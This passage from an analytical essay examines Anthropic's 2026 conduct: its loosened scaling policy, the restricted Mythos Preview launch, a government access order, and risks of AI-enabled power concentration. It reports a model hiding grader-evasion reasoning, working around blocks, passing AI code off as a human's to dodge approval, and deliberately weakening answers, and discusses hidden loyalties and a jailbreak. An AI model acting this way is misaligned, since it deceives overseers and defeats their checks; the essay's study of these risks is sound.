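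But outsiders had made decisions based on the promise, because some Anthropic employees had told them that the policy bound the company. The original promise was also the best evidence that Anthropic would stop even when stopping hurt it. If a company drops such a promise because keeping it might hurt the company, people have less reason to believe its next one.

The new standard also has a weakness: if Anthropic only has to match its rivals, its obligations shrink whenever theirs do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. GovAI had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. If every lab measures itself against the others, they can all become less careful while each truthfully claims to be no worse than the rest.

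Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, its largest jump in ability up to then. The timing also suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic may have changed the policy to make room for the model, though it did restrict the model's release. Either way, Anthropic no longer had a firm commitment to wait just as it was taking the lead. By July the policy was at version 3.4, which still contained a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

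### How good intentions can wear down caution

Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for these changes, but a former employee offers another. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in November 2026. Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that the trouble comes from the consequences of believing this.

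Someone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Any precaution that might lose it the lead then seems to do moral as well as commercial harm. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress. Eventually it came to see advancing the frontier as desirable.

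This is Tan's "saviour premium" inside a company, and it has the same effect whether or not the company is safer. A lab that saw itself as no better than the others would find it easier to let them get ahead. So the belief that makes people want a careful lab to win could gradually make that lab less careful, even if no one there becomes greedier.

Zarkesh's letter is one person's account, and people who leave a company disappointed are not a random sample of its staff. But the letter's outline of the strategy fits the public record. Anthropic gave up a possible head start with Claude in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, and in November 2026 it released the world's most capable public model.

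### Who could make Anthropic stop?

Anthropic's founders expected pressure of this kind and tried to protect the company with its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects the directors legally if they sacrifice profit for safety, but the public has little power to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

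Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. They could in principle replace directors who abandoned the company's mission. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

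The safety index's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance, the highest grade any company received, while Mowshowitz calls its structure unique and its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The board faced one real test in February 2026, when it had to decide whether to give up the promise to pause. The structure didn't prevent the change, and the board unanimously approved a new policy that made the company's central safety promise conditional, though the directors may simply have found the argument for it persuasive.

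In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but standing by its decision could have destroyed the company. The trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors could face the same problem, and the more Anthropic is worth, the more people stand to lose if the trustees act.

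Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, in what d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calls a "trillion-dollar IPO" (initial public offering). Investors reassess a listed company's value every trading day. If a company worth a trillion dollars announced a long pause and its shares fell by 20%, investors would lose $200 billion on paper, and many employees' savings would shrink. Shareholders who had bought in expecting rapid growth would have good reason to complain.

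A stock market listing may make a lab more honest about danger, though it doesn't make the lab more willing to stop. A company that misleads investors about serious risks can face lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic couldn't treat the warning about accelerating progress in its share-offering papers as mere marketing.

### What has caution cost Anthropic?

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, asked what kind of company Anthropic had become and listed nine reasons for concern. Four were about its drive to grow: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of its AI development work. Two were about version 3 of its scaling policy and a weaker "compliance framework" that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The rest were about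 its public conduct, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and the letter to Congress.

The last item was a leaked draft law that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no law.

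Amodei replied at length. As Mowshowitz summarizes the reply, Amodei regarded the four items about growth as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the changes to the company's rules as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft law better. He then gave his own list of choices from the past year that had helped safety and been "very costly to us commercially":

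- supporting SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models, after worrying results in trials and what looked like real attempts at misuse
- delaying the release of Mythos
- a dispute with the Department of War
- supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to companies based in China
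- publishing long reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Still, a company interested only in profit would not have made most of them, and few rivals could list as many.

But for nearly everything on that list, Anthropic lost revenue, stock or political favor rather than speed. Strict biological filters annoy some paying customers without slowing the next training run. While a model is off the market, the company's own researchers can still use it to build a better one. Export controls slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals more than they slow Anthropic. The argument for wanting a careful lab to win depends on that lab giving up time when it matters. Anthropic's best example is still the six months it held back the first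 Claude, when it was a small company with little to lose. OpenAI's pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra slowed it somewhat in 2026, which counts against the view that the two labs differ greatly in caution.

Amodei answers that the race to the top works much better when a company is at the frontier. This strengthens Calvin's complaint about second place, because a company that thinks it can't do safety from second place has to try to come first.

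Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, judges Anthropic by what its own leaders claim to believe. He considers the common defense that nobody can stop the race, but a company can at least take part more safely than its rivals. Unusually for someone who thinks any builder would fail, he isn't certain that this defense is wrong. But he is confident that a company that sets out to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything it can to "change the circumstances" that supposedly leave it no choice.

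Soares doesn't think Anthropic is doing that, and his evidence includes a television interview from September 2026. The journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked instead about Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That same month, Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%.

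Anthropic has made some real efforts to change the circumstances. In June 2026 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and it backed SB 53 when that was politically risky. Soares's argument can hold even if these efforts are worthwhile. If a company's leaders think their technology could end humanity, then supporting a few laws and publishing good reports may be more than any competitor does and still be far too little. A company could also do far more to warn the public without giving up any of its lead, so the usual excuse that rivals would overtake it doesn't apply to what Amodei told Cooper.

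## What did Anthropic do with its lead in 2026?

In spring 2026, Anthropic had a model that was better at breaking into computer systems than any its rivals had released. This is the best-documented case so far of a comparatively careful lab reaching a dangerous ability first, so what Anthropic did next is a small test of whether it matters which lab gets there first.

### A restricted launch

Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, the day its revised scaling policy took effect. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage internal systems. This was Anthropic's first such review, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Mythos*.

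The public learned about the model six weeks later. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a program that opened the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

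By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing the model to the public. It expected other developers, perhaps including some less committed to safety, to reach the same ability soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It also didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. In the system card, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said its scaling policy had not required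 the restriction.

Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy hadn't caught such an obvious danger. Hacking wasn't one of its major categories, even though Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. The restriction is therefore evidence that Anthropic's leaders used good judgment, but not that its rules would have stopped worse leaders.

A May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The slow part was now verifying, reporting and patching the flaws, rather than finding them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the program to about 150 more organizations.

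### How far ahead was the model?

Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in software. The second is exploiting the flaw, which means working out how to use it, for example to crash a program or take over a machine.

Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting software flaws. On an Epoch index that combines about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, the model scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

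Being seven months ahead of the trend is not the same as being seven months ahead of OpenAI. To compare the two models, we can work out when the trend line would have reached each one's score:

| Model | Release | Months ahead of trend | When the trend would reach its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, to partners | about 7 | early November |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, to the public | 2 to 3 | late June to late July |

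On these figures, Mythos Preview was 3.5 to 4.5 months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Some testers saw hardly any gap, either because they had tried an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5 or because both models scored near the maximum on their tests.

The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it.

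The curl project, which maintains a widely used code library, was a harder test. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI thinks the model had clearer advantages in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Those advantages could still matter a good deal when too few people are available to check the results.

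### A version for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable 5's extra safeguards, only to vetted partners.

The most important of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a class of forbidden behavior, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief trial.

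The limits on biology were broad because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons questions would be enough. It had paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI models and asked the pairs to use Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with general biologists outperformed all three pairs with plant disease specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models.

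Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were good enough, so the release was consistent with its plan. The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepts that the cautious rollout was justified, but argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

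### Limits on building rival models

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which users couldn't see. If someone asked for help developing frontier models, such as building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

In the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic justified the limit by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI in general, and particularly about helping developers whose systems would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards.

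Many AI researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. He said this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the case that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

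Anthropic apologized the next day, and by June 11 it had made the limit visible to users without removing it. Fable 5 now handed such requests to an Opus model and told the user, or in some cases refused them openly.

The limit can be both a safety measure and a way to hold back competitors. Under Plan C, a careful lab must protect its lead if it wants to use it up later, so refusing to help less careful rivals is part of the strategy. But as Howard implied, a company worried about the overall pace of AI would also have to consider its own use of the model. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering before its launch. The company judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It placed no comparable limit on itself at the time.

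### The government's order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

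The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

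Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the order took a well-guarded model off the market but left others on sale that could do the same thing. Anthropic is not neutral here, though it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Thompson wrote at the time that many facts were in dispute and that White House officials were accusing the company's leaders of treating legitimate security concerns too casually.

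To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

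Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement since then. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October it opened three levels of access for security professionals.

So a government could take away a company's best product with one letter, which also applied to some of the people building the next model. Anthropic had spent two months warning officials and the public about what such models could do, which may have made it an obvious target. If other labs conclude that warnings make them targets, they may say less about their own models' dangers.

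### If another lab had got there first

If a less careful lab had trained the same model on the same date, with the same lead, how much difference that lab could have made would depend partly on how soon rivals caught up.

GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within 16 days, but it is harder to say when anyone matched the stronger version that Anthropic's partners were using. If OpenAI stayed two to three months ahead of Epoch's trend, it would have matched that version in August or early September, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement, though this is an extrapolation rather than a test result.

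*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had asked for the limited release of GPT-5.6, so that release doesn't show what OpenAI would have done on its own. One older precedent is in OpenAI's favor. The company initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know what people might do with it.

A less careful lab might have released the model to everyone at once. That would have favored attackers, who can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to verify it, report it, write a fix and get people to install it. If that process took 45 days (an invented figure), an attacker who found a flaw on the first day would have had 45 days to use it. Under Glasswing, defenders had 63 days before the public got any version of the model, with the release of Fable 5. At 45 days per fix, that was enough time to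 fix any flaw they found in the first 18 days.

In practice, the head start was longer because Fable 5's safeguards block most hacking requests. It lasts until someone offers a similar model without such safeguards. Open models have trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests. If the same lag applies to hacking, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between December 2026 and February 2027.

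There is good evidence that the flaws existed and that Mythos Preview could exploit many of them. Epoch AI thinks that if this ability had been widely available, defenders would probably have had to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. How much damage attackers would have done is guesswork. No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits, and defenders had already begun their work.

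The lab might also have said nothing and used the model internally. Its researchers would have benefited, while defenders would have received neither the tool nor a warning. Anthropic's first six weeks with Mythos Preview were a little like this, although some partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Secrecy would have been most dangerous if someone stole the model, because nobody outside the lab would have known to prepare. Anthropic admits that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. Outsiders may be able to use a model even when its launch is restricted. The technology site VKTR linked to a report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch.

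Whether a lab would have kept quiet is guesswork, since secrecy would have meant giving up revenue and trusting its staff not to talk. Rivals also limit how long such a secret matters. If OpenAI had still released GPT-5.5 on April 23, defenders would have had a fairly similar tool 16 days later than they did, though perhaps without the free credits and the organized effort to use it.

Finally, the lab might have sold the model to one government. Intelligence agencies can use unpatched flaws to spy on other countries, so they have a reason to keep some secret. Every flaw they kept secret would have stayed unpatched in the software their own citizens use. By contrast, when Glasswing partners fix shared software such as Linux, they protect users in every country. Mowshowitz worried in April that the government might try to take over Mythos's abilities and use them for attacks.

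Any guess about what a government buyer would have done is even more speculative. The June order shows that the US government was willing to cut off foreign users, including foreign defenders, but the government was reacting to a reported jailbreak and hadn't bought anything. A government buyer could also have passed the flaws on to the companies that could fix them. An executive order of June 2 set up a clearinghouse in which several agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities.

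Anthropic's approach probably gave defenders between a few weeks and several months more to patch than immediate release or silence would have. But another lab would not necessarily have done worse. OpenAI ran its own program for finding flaws, called Daybreak, and might have planned a similar launch. The difference would probably have been larger with xAI, given its failing grade in the safety index.

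### Why the case says little about loss of control

A lab can reduce the risk of people misusing a model for hacking by giving it to fewer people. That doesn't help if the model itself has the wrong aims, because it could do the most harm inside the lab, where it has the most access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff used Mythos Preview widely for research, model training and security. The important decision for loss of control was therefore to start using it internally in February, after a 24-hour review, rather than to restrict its sale in April. Mowshowitz points out that putting a badly misaligned future model to work inside the company could already be fatal.

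Testing whether a model can hack is also much easier than testing whether it is aligned. Engineers can run an exploit and see if it works, but a model capable enough to recognize what its testers want can behave well during a test whatever its aims. Yudkowsky compared Mythos Preview's excellent alignment scores to those of a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write superb essays on Confucian ethics whether or not he believed in Confucianism.

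The documents do contain some warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, but Anthropic didn't think such behavior had disappeared completely.

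Anthropic also examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 by its own staff. In nine of them, or about 1%, the model worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to pass off AI-written code as a human colleague's so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. These failures did no great harm, but they suggest what a more capable model might do under weaker checks.

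In April and June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low". By the time it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it had raised the rating to "low", because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain about how its models behaved. This kind of risk is much easier to misjudge than whether an exploit works.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales but not research time, so the case provides no example of the sacrifice that Plan C requires.

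## Does a lead concentrate power even in careful hands?

Anthropic gave defenders time to patch their software by restricting Mythos Preview, but it also chose who those defenders were. Apple, Google and JPMorganChase could search their own systems for flaws two months before most of the world's companies had any version of the model. These choices were defensible, and any lab in the same position would have had to make similar ones, but Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make them. A lab that led the field with powerful AI would make much larger choices of this kind, and people couldn't judge how it would make them from a good record of preventing accidents.

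### How AI could help a few people take over

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The group might be the heads of an AI company, a head of state or senior military officers. Control of one powerful state would be bad enough, even without a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world.

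AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. A would-be dictator depends on soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of those troops and obeyed whoever was at the top, that person could keep governing after losing nearly everyone's support.

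AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone with access to the training process might teach a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its users. The model would pass ordinary tests by behaving normally until it was time to act for that person. If the army, the civil service and the banks all used it, that person could secretly influence all of them. Models that help train their successors could pass the loyalty on, so tampering with one model might corrupt many later ones.

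Finally, a few insiders might have exclusive access to the best models. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a million copies would have the equivalent of 100,000 expert workers. The copies could look for weaknesses in military networks or plan a political campaign, and none would alert a journalist unless trained to. People outside the lab, with weaker models, might not notice in time.

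Any leading lab has exclusive access to a new model from the day it finishes training it until a rival catches up, whatever its leaders want. Very capable AI would also give a lab the ability to replace soldiers and officials, though a government that bought the AI could use it this way too. Hidden loyalties depend more on motives, because someone has to train them into the model. But that person could be a single senior engineer or a foreign spy, so a lab with entirely honest leaders could still release a disloyal model. To prevent that, it would need good security and ways to inspect its models for hidden aims.

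A careful lab's leaders may be less likely to choose to seize power with any of these abilities. But if the lab stays ahead for years, those leaders could change their minds or be replaced, and a new chief executive or owner would inherit the same access.

### Power without a coup

A company can become very powerful without breaking any law. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes power centralization among its risks. In one participant's scenario, which doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover, the three largest AI companies gain power from the data they hold and sell that data to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

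People already disagree about who should control access to the best model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, criticizes Fable 5's limit on helping people build rival models, a limit that Anthropic at first hid from users. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons and that many lab leaders are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system".

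Konwinski also thinks concentration makes AI less safe, because fewer people can find a lab's mistakes. Universities that produced much of the underlying research can't afford to work at the frontier, where training a new model costs billions of dollars. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that it couldn't match the biggest labs' budgets. Unless a law required those labs to let researchers study their best models, the commons would therefore need their permission, which he wants researchers to be able to work without.

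The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, makes a more practical objection in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that restricting access to models uses up money and attention that governments should spend on patching software and making infrastructure harder to attack. While Washington was tightening control over Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but it worries that less friendly companies could later use the precedent to decide who gets AI and what answers they receive.

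The center also expects restrictions to fail soon, citing an estimate that open models trail the frontier by only six to nine months. If that estimate is right, Anthropic will control this ability for less than a year unless governments ban open models, which makes the center's fear of concentration less pressing in this case. But a few months of exclusive access could matter far more with powerful AI than with Mythos, because insiders might be able to do something irreversible in that time.

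A leading lab may also dominate its market. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A share sale that large pays for chips and also gives more people a reason to protect the company. Once pension funds own a large part of the company, a government that wants to restrain it has to consider the effect on people's savings.

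Wealth and expertise can then turn into influence over the law. After Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. All large companies lobby, and Anthropic had earlier backed a stronger version of California's AI law. But legislators depend unusually heavily on AI labs to explain the technology they are trying to regulate.

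None of this amounts to a power seizure yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. In 2026 those corrections mostly worked. When researchers complained about the hidden limit, Anthropic stopped hiding it within two days, and critics attacked the draft bill as soon as it leaked. The danger would be much greater if the company's power weakened the journalists, researchers and officials who do the correcting.

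### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before the IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, while warning that such AI might escape human control or leave too much power in too few hands. They call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

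Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories shared a fear of any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good".

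The signatories are more surprising than the charges, most of which were already public. Nate Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig also signed. Some signatories have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another company, River AI.

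People with such different views could agree on the statement partly because it doesn't propose an alternative. Supporters of open models generally want to spread the technology widely, while the pause campaigners who signed want nobody to build it. The signatories also describe Anthropic's rivals as racing toward superintelligence and don't claim that a victory by one of them would be better. Someone could agree with the whole statement and still think it would be worse if a less cautious lab succeeded first.

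Hendrycks's remark bears on the comparison between labs. A company that knows it is acting out of greed may expect others to stop it, and may even see why they should, while one convinced of its own goodness may see them as obstacles to saving the world. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests how that belief could make leaders reluctant to risk losing their lead. It could also make them reluctant to share power.

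### Would anyone else hold the power more safely?

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He writes that they control large data centers, know more than anyone else about using their models, and that some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could use their products to brainwash. He wants their governance to receive a lot of scrutiny. These statements don't limit what Anthropic can do, but they make it harder for the company to dismiss people who ask for limits.

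A stronger reply is that a less careful leader would hold the same power. The winner's lead is equally long in the two worlds being compared, so either lab would have exclusive access to the best model for the same number of months. Any danger that comes from being ahead is therefore present in both worlds. Any difference in danger depends on what the leaders want, what rules bind them and how well outsiders can watch them. If the less careful lab is worse in these respects, the danger of concentrated power is another reason to prefer the careful one.

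This reply fails if people watch a careful lab less closely because they trust it. Regulators might inspect a notoriously reckless company every week but accept a respected company's reports about itself. A careful lab could then have better motives but fewer outside checks. So far the trust hasn't protected Anthropic much, given the government's June order and the signatories of the November statement.

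One alternative is to spread powerful AI widely, so that no single lab can dominate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither pattern as automatically safe, because a technology that many people hold is harder to monitor. The danger grows with the number of holders. Suppose every group able to build a certain weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.1% a year. With 1,000 groups the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain that at least one will.

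Wide access also helps defenders, which may be enough to justify it for software. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, but no one can do that for human bodies, so the Stimson Center's preference for resilience over restriction is more convincing for hacking than for engineered diseases. People who fear a lab's power more than misuse will want to accept more risk of misuse to limit that power, but even the widest possible access wouldn't avoid both risks.

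### Does care about accidents bring restraint with power?

A lab might test its models meticulously and still believe that its own people should run the world. But there are reasons to expect caution and restraint with power to go together. Both require leaders to accept limits on what they do, and some precautions serve both purposes. Security that stops a model from escaping also makes it harder for an insider to divert copies of it. A tool that can find hidden aims in a model could also find a secret loyalty to the chief executive. The *AI Safety Index* ranks the five main labs in the same order for governance as for existential safety, apart from ties, although the same seven reviewers judged both.

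But fear of accidents can also be a reason to take power. Hassabis wanted less competition because he thought a single project with no serious competitor offered the best chance of safe AI. The "pivotal act" that CA23 attributes to Anthropic's strategy would go further. A lab that believes a rival is about to destroy the world has a strong argument for disabling that rival's data centers, while a lab that sees no danger does not. The act might save everyone, but it would also be a power seizure if nobody could check the lab afterwards.

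Success at alignment creates a further problem, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents as a dilemma. If AGI is misaligned, it may disempower humanity. If it is fully aligned, it pursues the goals of the humans who control it, which gives them more concentrated power than anyone has ever had. Plausibly, "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". A lab that is better at alignment is more likely to avoid the first danger and face the second.

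The seriousness of the second danger depends on what the lab aligns its AI to. A model that obeys every order from the chief executive is much more useful for a coup than one that refuses to help anyone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse such requests, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to strong AI. A careful lab has the skill to do this, but it would also have to want a model that would refuse its own leaders. People who think the world depends on their winning are less likely to want one.

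### One leader or several?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's last recommendation, to spread access among independent parties, conflicts with some plans for safety. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Merging the leading American labs into one project might end the race between them, but it would also give one organization the longest lead available.

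In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that merging western labs' AGI efforts into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow the race, and separate companies have some incentive to scrutinize one another's systems and compete on safety.

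The effect on the race with China is less certain. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources, try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to explain a pause.

A single project could also be either more secure or less secure than several. It would have fewer separate systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew very large, it could have more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into than several smaller projects combined.

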